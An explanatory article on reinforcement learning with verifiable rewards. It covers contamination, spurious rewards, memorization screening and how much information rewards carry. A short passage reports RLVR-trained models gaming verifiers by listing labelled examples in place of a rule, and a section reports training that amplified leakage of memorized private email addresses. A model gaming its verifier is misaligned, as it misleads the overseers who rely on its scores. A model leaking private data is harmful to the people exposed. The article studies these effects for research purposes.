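# When reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards yields lookup tables instead of algorithms

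## What reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards does, and what a lookup table would be

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, the program marks it, and the mark serves as the reward. Training then makes attempts like the rewarded ones more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, introduced the name, though researchers had rewarded models for correct answers before that. Much of the work uses mathematics and programming because answers there are easy to check. A program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests.

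When a model's score rises during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, the model may have learned how to solve a kind of problem, or it may have learned the right answers to its training problems without a method that carries over to others. Both outcomes can earn the same reward because of how a single training step works.

### One training step

Suppose the correct answer to a short arithmetic word problem is 417. The training program samples several complete answers from the model, called rollouts, which differ because sampling is random. A second program, the verifier, then assigns each rollout a reward. For grade-school word problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* compares the last number in the text with the answer on file. A match earns 10 and a wrong answer earns 0, though many later papers use 1 and 0. This verifier does not check the working that precedes the number.

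The rewards then have to become changes to the model. A common way of doing this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same problem and gives it a score, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight rollouts is correct and rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the group mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about 2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) computes the standard deviation this way, dividing by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one less than that number gets 2.47 and −0.35, which makes little difference.

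| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, even if every rollout was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about the same formula. The division by the standard deviation is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that it favours problems on which nearly all rollouts agree, and describes a variant that omits it. Under that variant, the lone correct rollout would have an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, which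 weakens the signal from hard problems where only one attempt in eight succeeded.

Finally, the training program updates the model's weights to make the text of rollouts with positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. A cap limits how much an update can gain from shifting the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word), and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new rollouts from the updated model.

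Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. That advantage is 2.65 whether the rollout is a page of valid working, a page of muddled working that happens to end in 417, or the bare number. The original formula slightly favors the bare number because it averages over the length of each rollout, which gives each token in a short rollout a larger push.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older method, trains the model to imitate given answers token by token. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO as one formula. In SFT, the text comes from a prepared collection and every token has a weight of 1, whereas in GRPO, the model generates the text and the weight depends on the advantage. SFT can therefore teach a model an answer it would never have written, while GRPO can reinforce an answer only after the model has written it.

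### Base models, epochs and pass@k

Here, the base model is the model before the reinforcement learning in question. Many papers use the term only for a model that has just finished pretraining, the long first phase of learning to predict text, but RLVR often starts later. The *DeepSeekMath* run started from a model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics, and it took its training problems from the same SFT dataset.

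An epoch is one pass through the training problems. Lambert says ordinary SFT runs for one or two epochs, while RLVR runs for hundreds or thousands over a small set of problems. Published runs often use fewer epochs. The test runs in *Tulu 3*, for example, went through 7,473 grade-school problems about 13 times. Even 13 passes give a model many chances to become familiar with a particular problem.

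Held-out problems come from the same source as the training problems but are not used in training. For example, in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues drew 500 mathematics problems from their training distribution and used them only for measurement.

Since a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, researchers also ask how often it succeeds when it may try several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

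pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible selections of k answers that include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight rollouts and one correct, pass@1 is 1/8. Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or one half, because half of all selections of four contain the correct rollout. (Putting 1/8 into the simpler formula gives 0.41, which is too low.)

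The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be wide. Codex, the code-writing model in that paper, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For many problems, it could produce a correct answer but seldom did, and RLVR trains a model to produce such answers more often.

### Lookup tables, algorithms and heuristics

A lookup table is a solution that pairs each listed problem with its answer and fails on any other. An algorithm computes the answer from the content of the problem, so it also works on unseen problems of the same kind. One way to make the difference exact is to measure how long a full description of the solution must be and how that length grows with the number of problems.

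A three-digit answer is one of 1,000 possibilities (000 to 999), so specifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits. If the answers follow no pattern that would allow a shorter description, a table of answers to 1,000 problems takes about 10,000 bits, and a table for 2,000 problems takes about 20,000. Either table takes some more bits if it must also identify each problem. The schoolbook procedure for addition consists of the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, so its description is the same length however many problems it is used on.

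Learning differs in the same way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes literal tables, which hold one value for each combination of situation and action. An update changes only one entry, so what the learner finds out about one situation, such as 256 + 161, doesn't help it with any other, even 256 + 162.

When there are few problems, a lookup table is a shorter description than a procedure. If a procedure took 50,000 bits to encode in a network (a figure chosen only for illustration), a table of three-digit answers would be shorter for any set of fewer than 5,000 problems. Training does not simply pick the shortest description, but this is a first reason to suspect that small training sets lead to lookup tables. A large model also has enough room for the table, so lack of capacity does not force it to learn the procedure. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris,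 Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 10,000-bit table would occupy fewer than 3,000 parameters out of billions.

Much of what neural networks do falls between a lookup table and an algorithm, and is called a heuristic, a rule that works on some range of problems but isn't correct in general. Suppose a model has one rule that gives the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers, and another that places the sum in a band of ten. If the first gives 7 and the second gives 410 to 419, the answer is 417. Neither rule does addition by itself, but together they give the right sum whenever the second rule picks the right band.

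*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" of roughly this kind. One neuron the paper examines favours outputs such as 5, 05 and 005, and the paper classifies it under two rules, one for a digit pattern in the result and one for a range of results. Such a collection is far more compact than a table because each rule applies to many problems, but its description still grows as the range of problems widens, because new ranges need new rules. A heuristic can also pass a test on held-out problems if they lie in the range where it works, so success on held-out problems is evidence against a table but doesn't show that the model has learned an algorithm.

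### Three routes to table-like behaviour

An RLVR run can end in something that behaves like a table in three ways, and each calls for its own evidence.

RLVR may store new answers in the weights. If a rollout reaches the right answer by luck, the update makes that answer more probable for that problem, and later epochs reinforce it. But the model must first sample the right answer. With eight rollouts per problem in each epoch, a model guessing uniformly among 1,000 answers would take about 125 epochs on average to receive its first reward on a problem. Real models rarely guess so blindly, and choosing among ten plausible candidates would shorten the wait to one or two epochs. Consistent with this, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that GRPO stored information about answers the model already sampled often, but none of the planted secrets that it rarely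 or never sampled.

**Recall.** The base model may already contain the answers because its pretraining text included the problems or their solutions. RLVR then only has to make the model give those answers more reliably. This worry is older than RLVR. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote their 164 test problems by hand because the public code they trained on already contained solutions to well-known ones. They counted more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from one programming-contest site.

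Results in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy under majority voting, where the most frequent of several answers counts, but did not improve pass@k. The paper concludes that training made the model produce correct answers more often when it could already produce them, and did not add fundamental ability. But those answers need not be memorized. A model that could add but often made errors would show the same pattern if training reduced the errors.

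The pattern also doesn't hold for every problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. An overall decline in pass@k can therefore hide real gains.

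The difference between storage and recall is one of degree. If the base model gives an answer once in a hundred samples, its weights already partly store that answer, and RLVR adds the rest.

**Listing.** The model's output may itself be the lookup table. Suppose the task is to state a rule that explains some labelled examples, and the verifier checks only whether the labels come out right. A list of the examples with their labels then gets the same reward as the rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports this shortcut in several RLVR-trained models. The weights need not contain any memorized answers, because the model has learned a general skill of writing lists, which the verifier wrongly accepts.

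### Why training reward cannot tell them apart

RLVR maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a sampled answer, averaged over the training problems. The reward does not depend on how the model arrived at the answer. If the correct answer to an addition problem is 417, two models that write 417 equally often earn the same average reward on that problem, even if one adds the numbers and the other recalls a memorized answer.

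*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a stronger result for the listing route. It compares two situations with the same verifier, starting model and training method, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the complete training record, including every prompt, sampled answer, probability and gradient, has the same distribution. Any alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both situations. Even when errors are known to exist, any method of guessing from this record whether a single accepted answer is correct will be wrong at least half the time under some possible truth.

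The proof assumes that the observer has no information about correctness apart from the verifier's marks, but people usually have some. Anyone who asked for a rule and got a list of ten named examples can see that something has gone wrong, and Moya and colleagues show that adding such outside judgements to training can reduce the errors. The proof also concerns only wrong answers that pass the verifier. Under storage and recall, the answers are right and the verifier correctly passes them, so the point there depends on the simpler argument about the two models.

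Training reward can rise with or without an improvement in general skill. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for 20 epochs on a standard set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. For the first five epochs, the success rate on the training problems and the accuracy on separate validation problems rose together. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06% while validation accuracy stayed near 72%. The later gain was confined to the practised problems, which is what storage would produce, though the model kept whatever general skill it had. In *Tulu 3*, by contrast, training reward and test scores rose together on all three kinds of task.

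Testing on held-out problems detects storage well, because an answer learned for one problem doesn't help with another. It does little to detect listing, because a model that lists cases can do so for a new problem too, and the same verifier will accept the result. Whether it detects recall depends on the pretraining text. If that text included the whole collection from which both the training and the held-out problems came, the model can remember the answers to both.

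## Checking what the model had memorized before training

If a base model has already memorized the answers to a set of problems, it has little left to learn from the reward, and even a reward that ignores correctness might raise its score. In 2025 researchers found a model whose score rose with such a reward, and they still disagree about whether memorized answers are the reason.

### Rewards that ignore correctness

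In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems in each run, changing only the reward. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
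| Incorrect | That most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer box with something in it | 13.8 |

(The answer box is a typesetting command in which mathematics models usually put their final answer.)

Two of the bad rewards still carry some information. A wrong answer that the model gives often may be close to the right one, so rewarding it also rewards mostly sound working, and the format reward favours rollouts that reach a final answer. The gains from the random reward are harder to explain. Most of the rollouts it rewarded happened to be correct, but that doesn't explain the gains, because GRPO compares each rollout with its group, and most of the unrewarded rollouts were correct too. Changing the probability of reward to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still gave large gains, at a different pace. A reward that was always zero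 changed nothing.

Shao and colleagues repeated the runs on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one, which did less for smaller models. The OLMo2 models showed clear improvement only with correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly did not change or got worse under spurious rewards.

The age of the test problems also mattered. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which the organizers wrote after the training data of all these models ended, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 10.2 and 4.5 points is less than two problems. Still, recall would produce large gains on old public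 problems and small gains on new ones.

### The partial-prompt test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model had seen the old problems by cutting each one short and letting the model continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which ends before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, worked through it and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

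They recorded how often the model's continuation exactly matched the rest of the problem, and how often it contained the correct answer. The rates below are for when the model was given the first 80%, 60% and 40% of each problem and always chose the most likely next token. LiveMathBench is updated regularly, and these results use the May 2025 release.

| Benchmark and model | Exact completion, % (80 / 60 / 40 shown) | Correct answer, % (80 / 60 / 40 shown) |
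|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 63.8 / 53.6 / 41.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 2.4 / 2.0 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 13.3 / 13.3 |
| AIME 2024, Llama3.1-8B | 13.3 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 3.3 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025, Llama3.1-8B | 10.0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 3.3 |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 9.0 / 2.0 / 3.0 |
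| LiveMathBench, Llama3.1-8B | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 2.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

The completion rates are hard to explain without contamination. Mathematical skill does not let anyone deduce the second half of a question from the first, and the same model completed none of the new problems when given 60% of the text. The 80% cut is weaker evidence because the last fifth of a problem is sometimes easy to predict, and both models completed a few problems at that cut even on AIME 2025.

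Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly when it saw the whole problems, so we can infer almost nothing about memory from its 2.4% at the 60% cut. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Instruct model's accuracy falls from 43.6% on whole problems to 15.0% at the 60% cut, or about a third of its original score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B falls from 72.2% to 53.6%, or about three quarters. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers four of the 30 problems correctly whether it sees all of each problem or 40% of it.

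### RandomCalculation

Contamination shows that the model could recall the answers, but not that random rewards worked by prompting it to do so. To test this, Wu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) needed problems that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 operations from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They ran the training once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step ones, each time using 700 expressions for training and 300 for validation.

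The answers often run to many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay. They used a graded one:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 6,490.42 and the model gives 6,490.92, the first penalty is 0.25, the second is close to zero, and the reward is about 0.75. An answer too high by 100 still gets a reward of 0.49.

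With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its typical reward eventually exceeded the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these gains faded on 10-step problems. When the researchers inverted the reward so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500.

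That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 has short-answer competition problems, many of which the base model can already solve, while RandomCalculation has long decimal arithmetic that the model does badly. If random rewards only help a model do what it already does well, they would fail on RandomCalculation even if contamination played no role.

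### Other explanations for the gains

**Formatting.** Much of the gain may come from the way the base model writes its answers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 inside its official chat template, the fixed text that marks out a user's question and the model's turn. Without the template the same untrained model scored 72.2%. That is a gain of 21.6 points with no training at all, almost exactly what the random reward achieved. A single worked example in the prompt did slightly better, taking the model from 51.0% to 75.4% in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). The same study found that up to about 20% of this model's answers on MATH-500 fell into repetition, against about 2% for a small Llama model. A reward for producing an answer box would train that away, which explains why the format reward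 helps Qwen and why Llama has less to gain. (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticized the low starting scores in this line of work.)

Formatting also includes where the answer appears, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared three 7B base models with four versions trained by RLVR with correct rewards, two of them from the same base model. The same outputs were marked twice, first with standard programs, most of which look for the answer box first, and then with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82% of the reported gain disappeared under the second marking. On MATH-500 and a grade-school set, switching from programs that read only the box to the second marking made almost no difference, because the base models already boxed nearly all the answers they stated. Misplaced answers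 therefore explain little of the gain on MATH-500. Unfinished answers might still explain more of it, because both markings count them as wrong.

The formatting and recall explanations are compatible. Better formatting explains how training raised the score, but not where the correct answers came from, and the model may have memorized some of the answers behind the 72.2% it scores without its template. Wu and colleagues propose that the model learns the format and then produces answers it had already memorized.

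Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. On average across the types of reward, 58.3% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

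They also tested whether code causes the improvement. Making every answer begin with a sentence that announces a Python solution raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. This accounts well for the difference between model families, since reinforcing the use of code can only help a model that already uses it and does so well. But when they rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped working, while the incorrect reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500. Code therefore explains only part of the improvement in this model.

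Clipping, GRPO's cap on each update, might turn a random reward into a push towards tokens the model already gives high probability. With the usual setting, the cap stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so the cap never limits its increase. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but this asymmetry could leave a net push towards likely tokens. This became the main explanation in the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*.

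Experiments disagree on whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve scores within 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two training methods without GRPO's shortcuts left the score flat under random rewards, as theory predicts, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They report that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. Under random rewards, however, that larger part averages out to zero, so a small correction that always pushes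 in the same direction could still add up. Their training runs are therefore better evidence than the calculation.

In their account, clipping lowers entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over fewer outputs. This helps when the most likely output is right and hurts when it is wrong. Clipping could therefore explain why a random reward favours existing preferences, but this doesn't establish whether a preferred output is a memorized answer or a good method.

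**Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues instead propose that random rewards harm a strong model less because it gives few wrong answers that could be rewarded. They used random rewards without clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model already trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the run broke down. On harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated and barely improved, while two stronger models made gains.

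This explains why strong models train more steadily, but the source of the gain remains unclear. In the paper's formula, the expected damage from random rewards equals the whole useful signal, so on average correct answers are not reinforced. The Llama result doesn't rule out recall either, since the paper notes that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. A more useful result is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce them.

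*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that random rewards can work without memorized answers. It tested OLMo-2, a 7B model whose developers released many intermediate versions, on computer-generated arithmetic problems. One version came from the end of the main pretraining, and the other had seen 5 billion more tokens from a selected mixture that included task-focused data. Each version was trained 16 times, on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average, while the later version gained 4.5, with one run going from 13.5% to 80.0%. Since the rollouts and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what the extra data had done to the model.

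Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. There was nothing to recall, but the best of 32 runs still raised the accuracy of a later version of the model from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. These figures come from the luckiest runs, and the averages in the shared-rollout experiment were far lower. Still, they show that the model was capable of a much better way of answering, and that training could find it by chance without any information about which answers were right.

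*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500, but weaker evidence that recall caused the gains from random rewards, because formatting alone could account for gains of that size. (A later section covers *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which looks for the answer in the network's layers.) A simple test would be to split MATH-500 into the problems the base model can complete from a fragment and those it can't. If recall is the cause, the gains should be concentrated in the first group.

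### Memorized email addresses

Recall is hard to isolate in mathematics because a model can also work out the answer. An email address that doesn't follow from a person's name has to come from memory or a lucky guess. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used such addresses to test recall directly in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*.

The researchers drew 200 names and their email addresses from a public collection of Enron emails, leaving out addresses that followed obvious patterns such as first name, dot, last name. They then trained three models with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions whose answers came from Wikipedia. None of the questions contained an email address or other private information. Before and after training, they checked whether each model, given a name, could produce the exact address within ten attempts.

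| Model | Addresses recalled before | After | Real addresses listed unprompted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The last two columns come from a separate request to list any Enron addresses the model knew, with no names given.

A model that guessed more often after training might recover more addresses by chance. As a control, Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 employees and checked that their addresses were absent from the collection. The models recovered none of these addresses at any point in training. However, the invented addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, which is hard to guess, so this result does not fully rule out good guesses at real addresses. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses unprompted, 82.0% were real before training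 and 82.2% after, whereas wild guessing would have lowered that share. Its refusal rate also stayed at 8.78%, so it was not simply answering more often. The other two models did refuse somewhat less often.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The results come from one collection of emails, and the "after" figures are from the training checkpoint with the highest recall, which biases them upward. The training also rewarded recalling obscure facts, and training on mathematics may bring out less memorized material. But the model produced email addresses more readily after training, even though it was never rewarded for producing them. RLVR can therefore bring out memorized material unrelated to the training problems.

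### Screening a base model

These results suggest a set of checks to run before training:

1. Collect the problems from all three sets: training, held-out and final test. Since the model may have seen all three, add problems of similar style and difficulty that somebody wrote after its data ended, or generate new ones.
2. Show the model the first 60% and 40% of each problem and record exact completions and correct answers. Do this without the chat template. Inside it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of MATH-500 correctly at the 60% cut, compared with 53.6% outside it, so a test in the template would have missed much of the problem. Draw ten or more samples as well as the likeliest continuation, since a model may produce a memorized answer only occasionally.
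3. Compare the old problems with the new ones, and the model with one from another family. A completion rate of 5% means little if new problems give the same rate.
4. Measure the untrained model on whole problems under several prompts, including one with a worked example, and mark the answers with a program that accepts them outside the box. Training should have to beat the best of these scores.
5. Run short training runs with random and format-only rewards beside the real one. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls. Use several random seeds, because single GRPO runs with random rewards can go up or down.
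6. Remove the problems that the model can complete, or report its results on them separately.

If the model completes the old problems far more often than the new ones, contamination is the likely reason. A negative result is much weaker evidence against contamination, because the test only detects problems whose original wording the model can recite. It can miss a problem the model saw translated or paraphrased, with the same answer.

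Later training can also hide signs of memorization. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base could complete 32.0% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while the finished Qwen3-8B could complete only 5.8%. Anyone who starts RLVR from a finished model should therefore test the earlier pretrained version too, if it is available.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, showed the same danger by contaminating models deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers, and tried ten methods of telling those questions from the other half. The best method ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After a short GRPO run on other problems, detection became harder, but the contaminated model still scored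 higher, averaging 45.6% against 40.5% for an uncontaminated model given the same further training. When they instead added the benchmark questions and worked reasoning as the last step in training an advanced reasoning model, almost every method did little better than guessing. The model had become equally confident on similar questions it had never seen.

Screening a model before training can also miss memorized data that the model reproduces only after training. Before RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced one of the 200 Enron addresses in ten attempts at each, so a screen would have found almost no memorization. After RLVR, it produced ten of the addresses.

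## How much about its training problems a rewarded model can store

Screening shows what a base model has already memorized. Whether RLVR can add new answers to the weights depends on how much information the reward contains about them, and a pass-or-fail reward contains very little.

### One bit per rollout

A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only if the model is equally likely to pass and to fail. A model that nearly always fails learns little from one more failure. If a rollout passes with probability p, one reward carries on average this many bits:

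H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the limit on what a model can learn from one problem at k · H(p) bits for k rollouts, which is never more than k. The text of the rollouts contains many more bits than that, but the model wrote it, and without the rewards it doesn't show how to do better.

SFT gives the model information with every token of the target text. A token the model gave a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one it fully expected carries none. If, for illustration, each token of a 300-token solution carries half a bit, the solution carries 150 bits, whereas eight rollouts of the same problem provide at most eight bits. Much of this extra information, such as the phrasing of one particular solution, is useless for the task. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT has to absorb it anyway,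 because nothing in a demonstration marks which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the useful features of a rollout correlate with the reward, and the rest tends to cancel out over many samples.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, notes that a model may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens for a single reward, and asks why reinforcement learning still works. Another post, *sft v rl* (2025), repeats an estimate by John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, that about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each provide at most 320,000 bits of information. At 150 bits each, the full solutions would need 1.5 million bits, so the model could not store them all word for word. But a lookup table of 10,000 three-digit answers would need only about 100,000 bits, well within the limit.

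The main obstacle to storing answers is that a reward carries much less than one bit when the model is unlikely to give the correct one. The second column below is −log₂ p, the information the model lacks about an answer it gives with probability p.

| Chance that a rollout is correct | Bits the model lacks | Bits in one reward | Chance of a correct rollout among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
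| 1/8 | 3 | 0.54 | 66% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.8% |

In the last row, a thousand rewards carry about 11 bits, roughly as much information as the answer contains. RLVR can therefore supply the information for a lookup table, but only extremely slowly for answers the model rarely gives.

### Storage measured in bits

Tan and colleagues measured how much each method stores in a LoRA adapter, a small set of new weights added to a frozen model. They used codelength, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text, which is −log₂ p if the model gives the text probability p. Suppose a secret code is drawn at random from 100 possibilities. A model that has no information about the code needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits to encode it. If a trained model gives the right code a probability of 1/2, it needs only 1 bit, so it has stored about 5.6 bits.

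The SFT and GRPO runs trained the same LoRA adapter, with 2.2 million weights, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes over the same 2,000 prompts. In separate tests on random text, LoRA adapters stored at least 2 bits per weight when trained for long enough. At that rate this adapter would have room for over 4 million bits, so lack of space did not limit either method.

The first task was three-digit addition. Learning to add shortens the codelength of every answer, including answers to sums the model has never seen, so Tan and colleagues counted only the bits saved on training answers beyond those saved on unseen ones. They also trained control adapters on other addition problems to see how much of this difference arose because one set of problems happened to be easier.

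| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen additions | 93.5–96.0% | 94.0% |
| Extra bits saved on the 2,000 training answers | 215 | 113 |
| The same measure for the controls | 22 | 55 |
| Bits specific to the training examples | about 193 | about 57 |

Neither SFT nor GRPO produced anything like a lookup table. Storing 2,000 sums from scratch would take about 20,000 bits, and SFT stored about 1% of that. But the model already got 77% of the sums right before training, so it had few answers left to memorize. The three-to-one ratio is also rough. The SFT controls varied widely across only three runs, and GRPO used a learning rate one tenth as large, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both GRPO settings are normal, but they could account for part of the difference.

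The second task rewarded memorization. Most prompts contained a made-up personnel record and asked for one field from it, such as an ID number. Tan and colleagues mixed in questions whose answers appeared nowhere in the prompt. One, for example, asked for a certain user's code, which was 49. Some of these secrets were two-digit codes of 6.6 bits, and others were eight-digit numbers of 26.4 bits.

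GRPO stored nothing of any secret, while SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit numbers. When a two-digit code was planted four times, so that the model saw it 12 times over three passes, SFT stored 5.4 of its 6.6 bits. The eight-digit numbers needed more repetition. SFT stored 4.5 of their 26.4 bits after one planting and 23.8 after sixteen.

The most frequent secrets show why. A code planted 64 times came up 192 times over three passes, with eight rollouts each time, for a total of 1,536 rollouts. Random guessing among the 100 codes would have been right about 15 times. The model was right between 0 and 10 times, depending on the secret, because it put some of its probability on answers that weren't two-digit codes. So in at least 182 of the 192 groups of eight rollouts, every reward was zero and the model learned nothing.

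The average codelength of these secrets fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, which raised the chance of the right code from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 480. For the code that the model hit ten times, the codelength fell by 0.48 bits, which made that code only about 40% more likely.

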